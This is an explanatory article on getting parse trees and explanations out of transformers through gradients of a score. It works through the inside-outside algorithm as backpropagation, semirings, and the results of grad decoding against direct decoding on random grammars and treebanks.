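# Reading structured outputs and explanations from the gradients of a transformer's score

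## Three ways to get structure out of a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of words or image patches into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) and computes its output from them. Transformers underlie ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. A transformer's output is usually small, such as a label or the next word. Linguists, engineers and people who audit models often want something with more parts, such as the grammatical tree of a sentence or the words that a decision depended on. They usually get this by attaching an output layer to the vectors and training that layer to produce the answer. Another way is to have the network compute a single number, use calculus to find how fast that number would change if each vector changed a little, and derive the answer from those rates of change, which together form the gradient.

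"Structure" is used loosely here for several kinds of output. A span is a run of neighbouring words, and a parse tree is a set of spans that nest without crossing, each with a grammatical label. A link joins two words or two spans. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) puts many such tasks into one format, in which a span or a pair of spans gets a label. In its examples, "is a global brand" is labelled "verb phrase", "Atmosphere" is linked to "fun" as its subject, and "Disney" is linked to a later "it" that refers to the same company. In an image, the structure is a region, such as the pixels that show a dog. The loosest case is a list of concepts that influence an answer, which has no structure beyond their ranking.

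### From words to hidden states, and back

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the phrase "bread with jam", we assume that each word is one token. The transformer looks up a starting vector for each token in a table and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information between positions, so the vector for "with" can come to depend on "jam". A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector at any layer is the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes out this sum in full.

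A hidden state is the vector that a transformer holds for one token at one layer. In BERT-large, a 24-layer model from 2018 that parsing researchers have used heavily, each hidden state has 1,024 entries. "Bread with jam" gives 72 hidden states, three per layer, not counting the starting vectors and the markers that BERT adds at the ends of a text.

The forward pass computes a transformer's output from its tokens. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, treat it as a graph in which each node applies one simple operation, such as an addition, a multiplication or an exponential, to the results of earlier nodes. Each operation has a simple, known derivative. The backward pass, or backpropagation, combines these derivatives by working through the graph in reverse from one output number. It multiplies the local derivatives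 along each path from an earlier node to the output, and if several paths connect the two, it adds the products. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, but backpropagation stores and reuses partial results, so its running time grows only in proportion to the number of connections.

The score is the number from which the backward pass starts. In ordinary training it measures error and is differentiated with respect to the network's weights, whereas reading out structure uses its derivatives with respect to the hidden states. The gradient at one hidden state is a vector of the same length as the state, 1,024 entries in BERT-large, and each entry gives the change in the score per unit of change in the matching entry of the state. Du and colleagues describe this as the answer to a "what if" question: if the state moved slightly in some direction, what would be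 the best linear estimate of the new score?

### Finding the phrases in "bread with jam"

The phrase "bread with jam" contains six spans: the three single words, "bread with", "with jam", and the whole phrase. In a standard analysis, "with jam" is a prepositional phrase and the whole is a noun phrase, but "bread with" is not a phrase. The task is to classify the spans this way, and there are three ways to do it with a transformer.

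**Direct decoding** applies an output layer to the hidden states. *Approximating CKY with Transformers* (Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman, 2023) is a simple example. To label the span "with jam", the parser joins the first half of the last-layer hidden state of "with" to the second half of the last-layer hidden state of "jam". A small feed-forward network then gives the joined vector a score for each grammatical label and one for "not a phrase", and the parser picks the option with the highest score. The same network scores "bread with" in the same way. During training, errors on the spans adjust both the transformer and the small network, so the hidden states change to suit the task.

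A **probe** is also a small classifier that takes hidden states and returns a label, but the transformer stays frozen and only the classifier learns. Tenney and colleagues gave their probe only the vectors inside a span, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come through those hidden states. They supplied genuine phrases and had the probe name the type. A probe for "bread with jam" would also need non-phrases such as "bread with" among its training examples. Training a probe cannot alter the hidden states, so success suggests that they already held the information. But the classifier could also have inferred the label from the words alone, so Tenney and colleagues ran the same probe on word vectors that ignore context and compared the two.

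A **gradient readout** takes its answer from the gradient of a score with respect to the hidden states. Khalighinejad and colleagues built one, called grad decoding, for the same parsing task. They average the last-layer hidden states of all the tokens and feed the average to a small network that outputs a single number, the score. A backward pass then yields a gradient for every token at every layer, and averaging over the layers leaves one vector per token. These vectors replace the hidden states used before, so half of the vector for "with" and half of the vector for "jam" go into an output network that picks the label.

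A gradient readout can use an existing model without further training. Suppose a classifier already sorts texts by topic. Its output for "food" can serve as the score, and the lengths of the score's gradients at "bread", "with" and "jam" rank the three words by how strongly the score responds to each. Most of the work in this second style of readout is turning such a ranking into a tree.

### A hidden state with two entries

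Real hidden states are too long to follow by hand, so take one with two entries, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, and let the score be their product:

score = h₁ × h₂ = 2

Raising h₁ by 0.1 increases the score to 2.1, while raising h₂ by 0.1 instead increases it to 2.2. The score grows by 1 per unit of h₁ and by 2 per unit of h₂, so the gradient is (1, 2). The derivative with respect to each entry of the state is the value of the other entry. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) uses nearly the same function, 3x₁x₂, as the prototype of an interaction, where the sensitivity to one input depends on the value of another.

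The gradient is accurate only near the current state. If both entries rise by 1, the straight-line estimate of the score's rise is 1 + 2 = 3, but the score rises by 4, from 2 to 6. The remaining 1 comes from the interaction between the two changes, which a sum of separate slopes leaves out.

Multiplying the gradient by the hidden state, entry by entry, gives gradient × activation:

(1 × 2, 2 × 1) = (2, 2)

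This is a first-order estimate of each entry's contribution to the score. Here it is exact for one entry at a time, since setting either to zero reduces the score from 2 to 0. But the two contributions add up to 4, twice the actual score, because both count the same product.

The two quantities can also differ completely. At the state (0, 5), the gradient of the product is (5, 0), while gradient × activation is (0, 0). The score would react strongly to a change in h₁, but h₁ currently contributes nothing. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) recommends the term "sensitivity" for what a gradient measures and "saliency" for what a gradient multiplied by the input measures. Someone who asks which words a decision was based on usually wants saliency.

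If we replace the product with a linear score, 3h₁ + h₂, the gradient is (3, 1) at every state, including (2, 1) and (5, 1). The gradient alone therefore carries no information about the input, and a parser that used only such gradients would give every three-word sentence the same brackets. Gradient × activation still varies with the input, because for a linear score it is the fixed weight times the current value, as *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows.

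When a score depends on the last-layer hidden states only through their average, as in grad decoding, the same small change to any token's state has the same effect on the average. So "bread", "with" and "jam" all receive the same gradient at the last layer. Their gradients can differ only at lower layers, where attention and feed-forward steps still lie between the hidden state and the score.

### What a state contains and what a score responds to

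A gradient measures how the score responds to the state, whereas a probe can recover information that the score doesn't use. If the score is h₁ alone, its gradient at the state (2, 1) is (1, 0), with a zero in the second position because the score doesn't depend on h₂. A probe could still learn to report h₂ perfectly, because h₂ is part of the state.

In real models, what can be decoded from the hidden states differs widely from what the output depends on. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) recovered an object's colour with 85 per cent accuracy from a vision-language model's hidden states, but with only 14 per cent accuracy, about chance level, from the two numbers behind its yes-or-no answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that the features a truth probe weights most overlap by only about 12 per cent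 with those to which the model's choice of "True" or "False" is most sensitive.

Gradients can also carry information that the hidden state lacks. Most chat models process text from left to right, so the hidden state of "bread" cannot depend on later words, and no probe on that state can distinguish "bread with jam" from "bread with holes". But a score computed at the end of the phrase depends on all three words, so its gradient at "bread" can differ between the two phrases, for the same reason that the gradient at h₁ was the value of h₂. This is part of why gradients are appealing for reading structure, which is mostly about how words relate to one another. Only experiments can show whether a given model's gradients hold this information in a usable form.

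### Predicting a structure and explaining a decision

People use gradient readouts for two purposes, and the same calculation means something different in each.

One purpose is to predict a structure with a model trained for the job. Khalighinejad and colleagues train on sentences paired with their correct trees, penalising wrong labels on spans. The training data gives no correct value for the score, so the score settles at whatever value produces useful gradients, and there is no particular reason to expect it to mean anything to a person. This does no harm, because the test is whether the predicted tree matches the correct one. The extra computation is justified if the gradients give better trees than direct decoding does.

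The other purpose is to explain a decision of a model that already exists. In the classic case, which predates the transformer, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took a network that had learned to classify photographs from class labels alone, without object locations. They used the network's number for a class, such as "dog", as the score and ran one backward pass to the pixels. The pixels with the largest derivatives tended to lie on the object. They then turned these maps into boxes by grouping pixels by colour, and entered a 2013 contest in locating objects. Their five guesses did not include the correct box 46.4 per cent of the time, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winning system, which did learn from location data. Barez and colleagues point out that the same method also applies to internal states. When it is applied to a transformer's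 hidden states instead of pixels, it is a gradient readout in the sense used here.

In this second use, the score is the network's output for "dog", so it has a meaning before anyone differentiates it. However, there is no ground truth to check the explanation against. A box drawn by a person shows where the dog is, but the network may have relied on the leash or the grass. A map that highlights the grass could therefore explain the score correctly when a map that highlights the dog does not.

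## Getting an exact parse by differentiating a parser's total score

An older kind of parser computes a score that combines the weights of all possible trees for a sentence. The derivatives of that score are the probabilities of the phrases in those trees, so we can interpret them without the checks that a photograph classifier's gradient needs. The proof takes a few lines, and Eisner (2016) works through it in detail in *Inside-Outside and Forward-Backward Algorithms Are Just Backprop*.

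### A grammar with weights

A context-free grammar is a list of rules for building phrases out of smaller phrases. The rule PP → P NP, for example, makes a prepositional phrase (PP) from a preposition (P) and a noun phrase (NP). A weighted grammar also gives each rule a nonnegative weight, and the weight of a parse tree is the product of the weights of its rules. The simplest algorithms assume Chomsky normal form, in which every rule yields either two labels or one word.

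Here is a small grammar for "bread with jam":

| Rule | What it builds | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| PP → P NP | "with jam" | 3 |
| X → NP P | "bread with" | 1 |
| NP → NP PP | the whole, from "bread" and "with jam" | 1 |
| NP → X NP | the whole, from "bread with" and "jam" | 1 |

Three more rules, each with weight 1, label the single words NP, P and NP. X labels a grouping that linguists would reject but the parser has to consider.

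This grammar allows two trees. The tree that groups "with jam" has weight 3, and the tree that groups "bread with" has weight 1, so the total is 4. Dividing each weight by the total gives the trees' probabilities under the grammar, 0.75 and 0.25. If someone chose the weights badly, the arithmetic would still be exact, but the wrong tree would get the higher probability.

Parsers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product of weights into a sum. The logarithm of a rule's weight is its log potential, the amount the rule adds to the total of any tree that uses it. The log potential of PP → P NP is log 3, about 1.10, and all the others here are zero.

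### Filling in the chart

With two trees, anyone can add up the weights by hand. But there are 1,767,263,190 ways to bracket a 20-word sentence into pairs, even before labels come into it. The inside algorithm finds the total without listing the trees. It fills in a chart, a table with one entry for each span and each label, where each entry holds the combined weight of every way to build that label over that span. It works from short spans to long ones:

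1. **Single words.** "Bread" as NP, "with" as P and "jam" as NP each get the weight of their word rule, which is 1.
2. **Two-word spans.** The entry for "with jam" as PP is the weight of the rule times the entries for the two halves, 3 × 1 × 1 = 3. For "bread with" as X it is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.
3. **The whole phrase.** Splitting after "bread" gives 1 × 1 × 3 = 3, and splitting after "with" gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Both produce an NP, so the algorithm adds them and gets 4.

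The last entry is the total weight of all trees, which Eisner writes as Z. The score to differentiate is log Z, the log-partition function.

The algorithm saves time by reusing entries. In a long sentence, a huge number of trees may contain "with jam" as a PP, but the algorithm computes the weight of that phrase only once. For every span, it tries every rule at every possible split point. A 20-word sentence has 1,330 combinations of span and split point, and a 40-word sentence has 10,660, about eight times as many. The running time therefore grows with the cube of the sentence length, multiplied by the number of rules.

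The inside algorithm's loops come from the CKY algorithm of the 1960s, which only determines whether a grammar can produce a sentence. CKY's chart holds "true" or "false" instead of weights. Goodman's *Semiring Parsing* prints the two algorithms one after the other, and they are almost identical. The inside algorithm replaces "or" with addition, "and" with multiplication, and "true" with rule weights.

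### Why the derivative is a probability

Suppose the log potential of PP → P NP rises by a tiny amount ε. Every tree that uses the rule once has its weight multiplied by e^ε, which is very close to 1 + ε. Trees that don't use the rule keep their weight. So Z grows by ε times the combined weight of the trees that use the rule, and log Z grows by that amount divided by Z:

∂ log Z / ∂ (log potential) = (weight of the trees that use the rule) / (weight of all trees)

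The right-hand side is the probability that a tree drawn at random, in proportion to its weight, uses the rule, which is 3/4 in the example. If the rule's log potential rises by 0.01, the weight of the first tree goes from 3 to about 3.030, the total goes from 4 to about 4.030, and log Z rises by about 0.0075, or 0.75 per unit of log potential. The same calculation gives 0.25 for X → NP P.

But a tree for a longer sentence may use the same rule several times, and then the derivative is the expected number of uses, which can exceed 1. Eisner therefore gives the rule a separate log potential for each place in the sentence where it could apply. No tree can use a rule twice in the same place, so each of these derivatives is a probability. A log potential for a labelled span works the same way.

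### The outside pass is backpropagation

Nobody has to compute these derivatives one at a time. The inside algorithm consists entirely of multiplications and additions, and backpropagation has a simple rule for them. Eisner takes a single step of the form

x += y₁ × y₂

and writes the derivative of Z with respect to any quantity as its adjoint. The backward pass then adds two operations for this step:

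adjoint(y₁) += adjoint(x) × y₂

adjoint(y₂) += adjoint(x) × y₁

Each factor receives the adjoint of the result times the other factor, just as the gradient of h₁ × h₂ with respect to h₁ was h₂. The "+=" adds up the contributions from every step that uses the same quantity. A step in the chart multiplies three numbers (a rule's weight and two smaller entries), so it needs three such operations.

In the example, the backward pass starts at the whole phrase with an adjoint of 1. The split after "bread" multiplied a rule weight of 1, an entry of 1 for "bread" and an entry of 3 for "with jam". So "with jam" receives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, while "bread" receives 1 × 1 × 3 = 3. The split after "with" gives "bread with" an adjoint of 1, and from there another 1 flows down to "bread", for a total of 4. Carrying on in this way completes the table:

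| Span and label | Chart entry | Adjoint | Entry × adjoint ÷ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bread", NP | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| "with", P | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| "jam", NP | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| "bread with", X | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| "with jam", PP | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| "bread with jam", NP | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is the probability that the tree contains each span. Both trees contain the three words and the whole phrase, so those spans have probability 1.

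James Baker published this algorithm in 1979 as the inside-outside algorithm, long before computational linguists described it as backpropagation. Textbooks usually derive its second half, the outside pass, from scratch. They define the outside weight of a span as the combined weight of everything that could surround it in a tree. The inside weight covers what lies within the span, so the product of the two is the total weight of all trees that contain the span. Eisner shows that the outside weight equals the adjoint, and that the traditional outside pass carries out the steps of backpropagation. Automatic differentiation software can therefore produce the outside pass from the inside algorithm alone.

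Each value in the last column of the table is a chart entry multiplied by the derivative of log Z with respect to that entry. This is gradient × activation with a chart entry in place of a hidden state. Here the product is exact rather than an estimate, because a tree uses a given chart entry at most once, so Z is a linear function of each entry. Deleting "with jam" from the chart would lower Z from 4 to 1, and this drop of 3 equals the entry times its adjoint.

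By Eisner's count, the backward computation is at most twice the size of the forward one, so backpropagation also takes time cubic in sentence length. Gildea (2020), in *Efficient Outside Computation*, describes a slower method that doesn't use backpropagation. To get the total weight of the trees containing one span, a parser can remove every span that crosses it and run the inside algorithm again. Repeating this for about n² spans raises the running time to the fifth power of sentence length. Eisner treats any such slowdown as a warning sign, and cites a published parser that had a cubic inside algorithm but a fifth-power method for the probabilities. *Evaluating ∇f(x) is as fast as f(x)*, from Graduate Descent, points out that backpropagation needs more memory, because it normally has to keep every intermediate value from the forward pass.

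### Replacing the sum with a maximum

To get the single best tree instead of span probabilities, the parser can keep the same loops but take the larger of two values wherever it used to add them. The entry for the whole phrase becomes the maximum of 3 and 1, which is 3, the weight of the best tree.

If the log potential of PP → P NP, a rule in the best tree, rises by 0.01, the logarithm of the maximum also rises by 0.01, so the derivative is 1. If the log potential of X → NP P, a rule in the other tree, rises by 0.01, that tree gets slightly heavier but the maximum stays the same, so the derivative is 0. The gradient is therefore a list of ones and zeros that marks the rules in the best tree. The usual method, the Viterbi algorithm, records the highest-scoring option at each chart entry and then traces those choices back from the top. Differentiating the maximum finds the same tree with no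 extra code.

The swap works because sum and product, like maximum and product, form a semiring. A semiring is a set of values with two operations, one that combines alternatives and one that joins the parts of a single structure. Both operations must be associative, and the order of alternatives must not matter. Each operation needs a neutral element (0 for addition, 1 for multiplication), and joining anything to the neutral element of the first operation must give that element back, as multiplying by 0 gives 0. The condition that does the real work is distributivity. For ordinary numbers it reads

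a × b + a × c = a × (b + c)

and it lets a parser combine the alternatives for a small phrase once, before building anything larger on top. Maximum also satisfies it, since a × max(b, c) equals max(a × b, a × c) when no weight is negative. Goodman shows that one description of a parser can serve for any suitable semiring. With "bread with jam" the same loops give:

| Operations | Result for the whole phrase | Meaning |
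|---|---|---|
| "or" and "and" | true | the grammar allows the phrase |
| + and ×, with every weight set to 1 | 2 | number of trees |
| + and × | 4 | total weight |
| maximum and × | 3 | weight of the best tree |

Goodman found that outside values need separate treatment, because changing the operations in the forward loops isn't enough to produce them. Gildea shows that an efficient outside pass exists for every semiring in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter and each operation takes constant time. *An Algebraic Formalization of Forward and Forward-backward Algorithms* (Azuma, Shimbo and Matsumoto, 2017) treats the inside-outside algorithm and backpropagation as two cases of one scheme over such semirings. Du and colleagues later applied semirings to backpropagation through neural networks.

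### What happens at a tie

Suppose PP → P NP has weight 1 instead of 3, so the two trees tie. Raising the rule's log potential raises the maximum by the same amount, but lowering it changes nothing, because the other tree still has the maximum score. The slope is 1 on one side and 0 on the other, so the maximum has no derivative at this point. *Differentiable Dynamic Programming for Structured Prediction and Attention* (Mensch and Blondel, 2018) explains that it has a set of subgradients instead. A subgradient is the slope of a straight line that touches the function at the point and never rises above it. Here (1, 0), (0, 1) and every mixture of them, such as (0.5, 0.5), are subgradients.

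Software has to return one of them. According to its documentation, PyTorch's *torch.amax* divides the gradient evenly among equal maxima, which gives 0.5 for each bracketing, so the result is not a tree. The related function *torch.max*, applied along one dimension, sends the whole gradient to a single element. This gives a tree, but the choice between the two bracketings is arbitrary.

Some parses tie whatever weights the rules have. In Goodman's worked example, the three-word string "xxx" has two bracketings that use the same rules the same number of times, so their weights are always equal (here, 0.1024 each). Only weights that depend on position could separate them.

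The sum still has a gradient at a tie, 0.5 and 0.5. Mensch and Blondel connect the two versions with a setting, γ, that controls how much the maximum is smoothed. For the smoothing that corresponds to log Z, this amounts to raising each tree's weight to the power 1/γ before computing probabilities. At γ = 1, the original example gives 0.75 and 0.25. At γ = 0.5, the weights become 9 and 1, and the gradients 0.9 and 0.1. At γ = 0.1, the better tree's gradient is more than 0.9999. Smoothing matters for training because the best tree stays the same under most small changes to the weights and then switches abruptly. Its own derivatives are therefore zero or undefined, and gradient descent cannot learn through it.

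### Graphical models and a practical library

The argument doesn't depend on grammar. *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Darwiche, 2000; expanded in a 2003 journal article) gives the same result for Bayesian networks, which describe how the probabilities of several variables depend on one another. Darwiche writes the network as a polynomial with one term for each combination of the variables' values, and gives each value a switch that is 1 if the value fits the evidence and 0 if it doesn't.

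A small network in Park and Darwiche, in *A Differential Semantics for Jointree Algorithms*, has a variable A that is true with probability 0.6. Another variable, B, is true with probability 0.2 if A is true and 0.7 if A is false. If someone observes that B is true, the polynomial reduces to

0.12 × (switch for "A true") + 0.28 × (switch for "A false")

With both switches at 1, this equals 0.40, the probability of the observation. The derivative with respect to the first switch is 0.12, and dividing by 0.40 gives 0.3, the probability that A is true given the observation. As in parsing, the full polynomial has exponentially many terms, and a compact circuit of additions and multiplications plays the role of the chart. Park and Darwiche showed that the jointree algorithm, a standard method for such networks, evaluates this circuit in its inward pass and differentiates it in its outward pass.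 *Evaluating influence diagrams with decision circuits* (Bhattacharjya and Shachter, 2012) added maximisation to the circuits so that they could also choose the best decision.

*Torch-Struct* (Rush, 2020) turned the idea into a library for PyTorch. A neural network supplies the log potentials, and the library returns span probabilities, the best structure or random samples. For each type of structure, the programmer writes only the function that computes the log-partition function, in 20 to 70 lines of code. Automatic differentiation then gives the probabilities, or the best structure if the semiring is swapped. Sampling needs a modified backward pass that draws a choice at each step. Rush checked the results on small cases by listing every structure.

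The identities were well known, but Rush notes that few people used them in practice. Automatic differentiation was often faster on graphics processors than hand-written two-pass algorithms, and it was much simpler. The library covers sequences of labels, alignments between two sequences and several kinds of tree. For trees of word-to-word links that may cross, it computes the total from the determinant of a matrix, without a chart, and the gradient still gives the probability of each link.

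### Where the guarantee stops

The gradient is exact in this sense only if the score sums or maximises over all the candidate structures. Parsers often skip chart entries that look unpromising to save time, which breaks this condition. Eisner points out that backpropagation through such a pruned chart still works, but its probabilities cover only the trees the parser explored. If pruning removed "with jam" from the example, the total would fall to 1, and "bread with" would get a probability of 1.

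The other condition is that the derivative must be with respect to a quantity that belongs to one part of the structure, such as the log potential of one span. Suppose a transformer computes the log potentials and the inside algorithm then computes log Z. The gradient at each log potential is still a probability. But at the hidden state of "with", one step further back, the chain rule gives a sum over all the spans whose log potentials depend on that state:

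gradient at the hidden state = sum over spans of (probability of the span × gradient of its log potential)

In BERT-large this sum is a vector of 1,024 numbers, which can be negative or larger than 1, and no entry corresponds to a particular span. The sum alone is generally not enough to recover the span probabilities that went into it.

A general transformer score meets neither condition. Neither a topic classifier's output for "food" nor the single number that grad decoding differentiates is a sum over trees, and both are differentiated with respect to hidden states. The algebra therefore gives no reason to expect phrases in these gradients. If phrases can be read from them, that information comes from training.

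## Training a transformer to predict a parse from its own gradients

Grad decoding trains a transformer so that its gradients represent the phrases in a sentence. Khalighinejad and colleagues wanted a parser that doesn't use a chart, because filling one takes time cubic in sentence length. Their basic parser uses direct decoding, in which the transformer labels every span separately and never runs a parsing algorithm. But the best tree under a grammar is a gradient of the grammar's maximum score, so they thought a network might learn to parse more easily if its predictions also had to take the form of a gradient. This requirement is an inductive bias, a built-in leaning that can help or hurt depending on how well it fits the problem.

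### From a sentence to a tree

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the transformer on the sentence and average the last-layer hidden states of all the tokens.
2. Feed the average to a small feed-forward network, F, which outputs one number, the score.
3. Differentiate the score with respect to the hidden state of every token at every layer.
4. Average each token's gradients over the layers, which leaves one vector per token.
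5. For each span, join the first half of its first token's vector to the second half of its last token's vector.
6. Feed the joined vector to a classifier, C, which gives a probability to each grammatical label and to "not a phrase".
7. Assemble the likeliest spans into a tree.

Write hᵢ for the last-layer hidden state of token i, and hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ for its hidden state at layer l. With T tokens and L layers, the first four steps are:

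score = F((h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T)

gᵢ = (1/L) × (sum over all layers l of ∂score/∂hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾)

The fifth and sixth steps differ from direct decoding in a single letter. For the span from token i to token j, the label probabilities are:

direct decoding: softmax(C[first half of hᵢ; second half of hⱼ])

grad decoding: softmax(C[first half of gᵢ; second half of gⱼ])

Softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The classifier has one hidden layer in both versions.

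For "bread with jam" in BERT-large, the third step produces 72 gradients with 1,024 entries each, and the fourth reduces them to three vectors, one per token. Half of each vector is used for spans that start at its token, and the other half for spans that end there. All three tokens get the same gradient at the last layer, so only the gradients from the 23 layers below can distinguish "with" from "jam".

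The last step depends on the kind of tree. In Chomsky normal form, every tree over T words has exactly T − 1 spans of two or more words, so the parser keeps the T − 1 highest-scoring spans. For "bread with jam", it keeps two, ideally the whole phrase and "with jam". Trees drawn by linguists have no fixed number of phrases, so for these the parser takes the best label for each span and drops the spans whose best label is "not a phrase". It sorts the remaining spans by starting word, putting longer spans first when several start at the same word, and builds the tree from left to right.

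Training treats each span as a separate classification problem. A 20-word sentence has 210 spans, and the network is penalised for assigning a low probability to the correct option for any of them. Updating the network then requires differentiating through the gradient computation itself, a double backward pass that automatic differentiation software can handle.

### How much of exact parsing survives

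In an exact parser, the derivative for the span "with jam" is 1 if the span is in the parse and 0 if it is not. In grad decoding, the same span corresponds to 1,024 numbers taken from the gradients at two tokens, and a trained classifier must turn them into a label. The transformer and classifier learn together, so the gradients can encode the parse in any form the classifier can decode, and a large gradient at "with" does not necessarily mean that "with" begins a phrase.

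Training does not fix the value of the score either, because the score has no target of its own. Adding 100 to the score of every sentence would leave all the gradients, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. The link to exact parsing is therefore only an analogy.

Khalighinejad and colleagues gave up a closer match to save computation. A more faithful version would give the score function an input the size of a chart. But a 20-word sentence has 210 spans, and because a transformer's attention compares every item with every other, each layer would make 44,100 comparisons instead of 400. Computation would grow with the fourth power of sentence length, which is worse than for the chart parser they wanted to replace. With one vector per token, it grows only with the square.

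A network that classifies spans independently may also select two that cross, such as "bread with" and "with jam", so it has to learn to avoid such combinations. A chart parser can't produce them because it only builds phrases from smaller phrases that fit together.

### Tests on random grammars

A treebank is a collection of sentences that linguists have annotated with trees. A network that does well on a treebank has learned to predict the linguists' trees, but this is weak evidence that it does anything like CKY, because no known grammar produced those trees. Khalighinejad and colleagues therefore also generated random grammars. Given such a grammar, a computer can calculate the best tree for any sentence and compare the network's answer with it.

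Each grammar had 20 nonterminals (which act as grammatical labels), a vocabulary of 5,000 words, and 100, 400 or 800 rules for combining labels. Sampled training sentences were added until accuracy stopped rising, at about 200,000, so that a shortage of examples could not explain the errors. Another 2,000 sentences were used for evaluation. Sentences averaged 18 words and had at most 30.

More rules for the same 20 labels usually mean more ways to parse a sentence. The researchers measured this ambiguity as the entropy of the trees given the sentence, which was 0.35, 3.99 and 9.74 for the three grammars. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, these values correspond to choosing among about 1.4, 54 and 17,000 equally likely trees.

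Some of the networks used layer sharing, in which every layer has the same weights, so the transformer applies one operation repeatedly. The idea comes from earlier designs, such as the Universal Transformer, for algorithmic tasks. It suits parsing because the same rules apply to short and long phrases. One network also had a copy gate, which lets a hidden state pass through a layer unchanged. All the networks started from random weights.

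The results are F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of predicted labelled spans that are correct with the share of correct labelled spans that the parser found.

| Network | 100 rules | 400 rules | 800 rules | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct decoding, separate layers | 98.31 | 87.86 | 74.80 | 89.6 |
| Direct decoding, shared layers | 98.61 | 89.89 | 79.91 | 11.1 |
| Direct decoding, shared layers, copy gate | 98.97 | 89.43 | 78.64 | 11.9 |
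| Grad decoding, shared layers | 99.06 | 91.07 | 81.78 | 11.7 |

Grad decoding scored highest on all three grammars, beating direct decoding with shared layers by 0.45, 1.18 and 1.87 points. The gain grew with ambiguity, but it closed a smaller share of the remaining gap to 100 on the hardest grammar (9 per cent) than on the easiest (about 32 per cent). On the hardest grammar, which has 800 rules, grad decoding beat the plain transformer by 7 points, of which 5.1 came from sharing the layers and 1.9 from the gradients.

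When several trees tie for best, F1 can penalize the network for picking a different one from CKY. So the researchers also compared the log probabilities of the predicted tree and CKY's tree, averaged over the rules used. On the hardest grammar, grad decoding matched more of CKY's spans than direct decoding with shared layers, but its trees were hardly more probable under the grammar. The gap to the best tree was 0.28 for grad decoding and 0.29 for direct decoding, so in both cases a rule in the predicted tree was on (geometric) average about three quarters as probable as one in the best tree.

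Grad decoding also beat direct decoding in a smaller experiment, where the researchers pretrained transformers to fill in missing words in 500,000 sentences from the 800-rule grammar, then taught them to parse. With shared layers, direct decoding scored 78.88 and grad decoding 80.64, a gain of 1.76 points. Pretraining raised the plain transformer's score from 74.80 to 78.14 but lowered the scores of both networks with shared layers by about a point.

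No version came close to CKY on the ambiguous grammars, which the researchers took as evidence that their transformers had not learned the algorithm. They limited this claim to the networks and training methods they tried. The experiment also used only one grammar of each size, so it can't separate the effect of ambiguity from that of having more rules to learn.

### Tests on real sentences

For human languages, the researchers started from BERT models, which had already learned from large amounts of text, and trained them further on treebanks. Their comparison was a parser by Kitaev, Cao and Klein that runs a version of CKY on top of BERT. These are the F1 results on test sentences, using their own rerun of that parser:

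| Parser | English | Chinese | German | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with CKY | 95.48 | 92.13 | 90.32 | 88.55 |
| Direct decoding | 95.64 | 90.54 | 90.13 | 89.05 |
| Grad decoding | 95.16 | 91.25 | 89.63 | 88.46 |

Direct decoding compares well with the chart parser, which is perhaps the work's most useful practical result. Grad decoding lowered the score by about half a point in three of the four languages. In Chinese it raised the score by 0.71 points, but the result was still below the chart parser's. The Chinese test set is by far the smallest, with 348 sentences against 2,416 for English and 5,000 for German, although grad decoding also scored higher on a separate set of 352 Chinese development sentences.

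The researchers think grad decoding needs shared layers. BERT's 24 layers have different weights, and forcing them to be equal would discard much of what BERT learned. To test this explanation, they trained transformers of the same size from scratch on the treebanks. On development sentences, grad decoding with shared layers scored 89.91 in English, against 90.07 for direct decoding with separate layers. In Chinese, it scored 81.76 against 80.98. Grad decoding's deficit in English therefore shrank from 0.43 points with BERT to 0.16, and its advantage in Chinese grew from 0.58 to 0.78.

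It is unclear why sharing weights across layers should matter for gradients in particular. One possible explanation, which the experiments don't test, is that the fourth step averages gradients from different layers, and this makes more sense if every layer uses the entries of a hidden state in the same way. With separate weights, a feature that helps the parser at layer 5 might be cancelled out by an unrelated one at layer 20.

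Starting from BERT instead of from scratch raised direct decoding's scores by more than 5 points in English and 12 in Chinese. For anyone who only wants a good parser, that gain is too large to give up so that grad decoding can share its layers.

### Comparisons still missing

Grad decoding does more computation per sentence than direct decoding because every prediction includes a backward pass. None of the direct decoders was given extra computation to match. A direct decoder with shared layers could easily match it without adding weights, by applying the same layer more times. If that decoder also reached 81.78 on the hardest grammar, the gain would come from the extra computation and not from the gradients.

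The two parsers also differ in their classifier's input, which is an average over all the layers in grad decoding but only the last layer in direct decoding. Information about short phrases may be easier to find in the middle of a transformer, so direct decoding should also be tested with hidden states averaged over layers. On the random grammars, no network combined grad decoding with separate layers. The claim that grad decoding needs shared layers therefore rests mostly on comparing BERT with networks trained from scratch, which differ from BERT in many other ways.

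The differences of 0.45 and 0.7 points could also be due to chance. Each main result comes from one run with one fixed random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the other random choices in training. Repeated runs of the same network usually differ somewhat, and without repeats there is no way to tell whether these differences are larger than that variation. The researchers also report that grad decoding is more sensitive than direct decoding to hyperparameters, the settings a person chooses before training, such as the size of each weight update. They searched the same grid of settings for both methods, which is fair, but this sensitivity makes it especially important to test several seeds.

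Grad decoding beat direct decoding with shared layers on all three random grammars, and did so again after the extra word-filling training. This consistency makes luck alone a less likely explanation for the results on the two harder grammars, but the extra computation could still be the cause.

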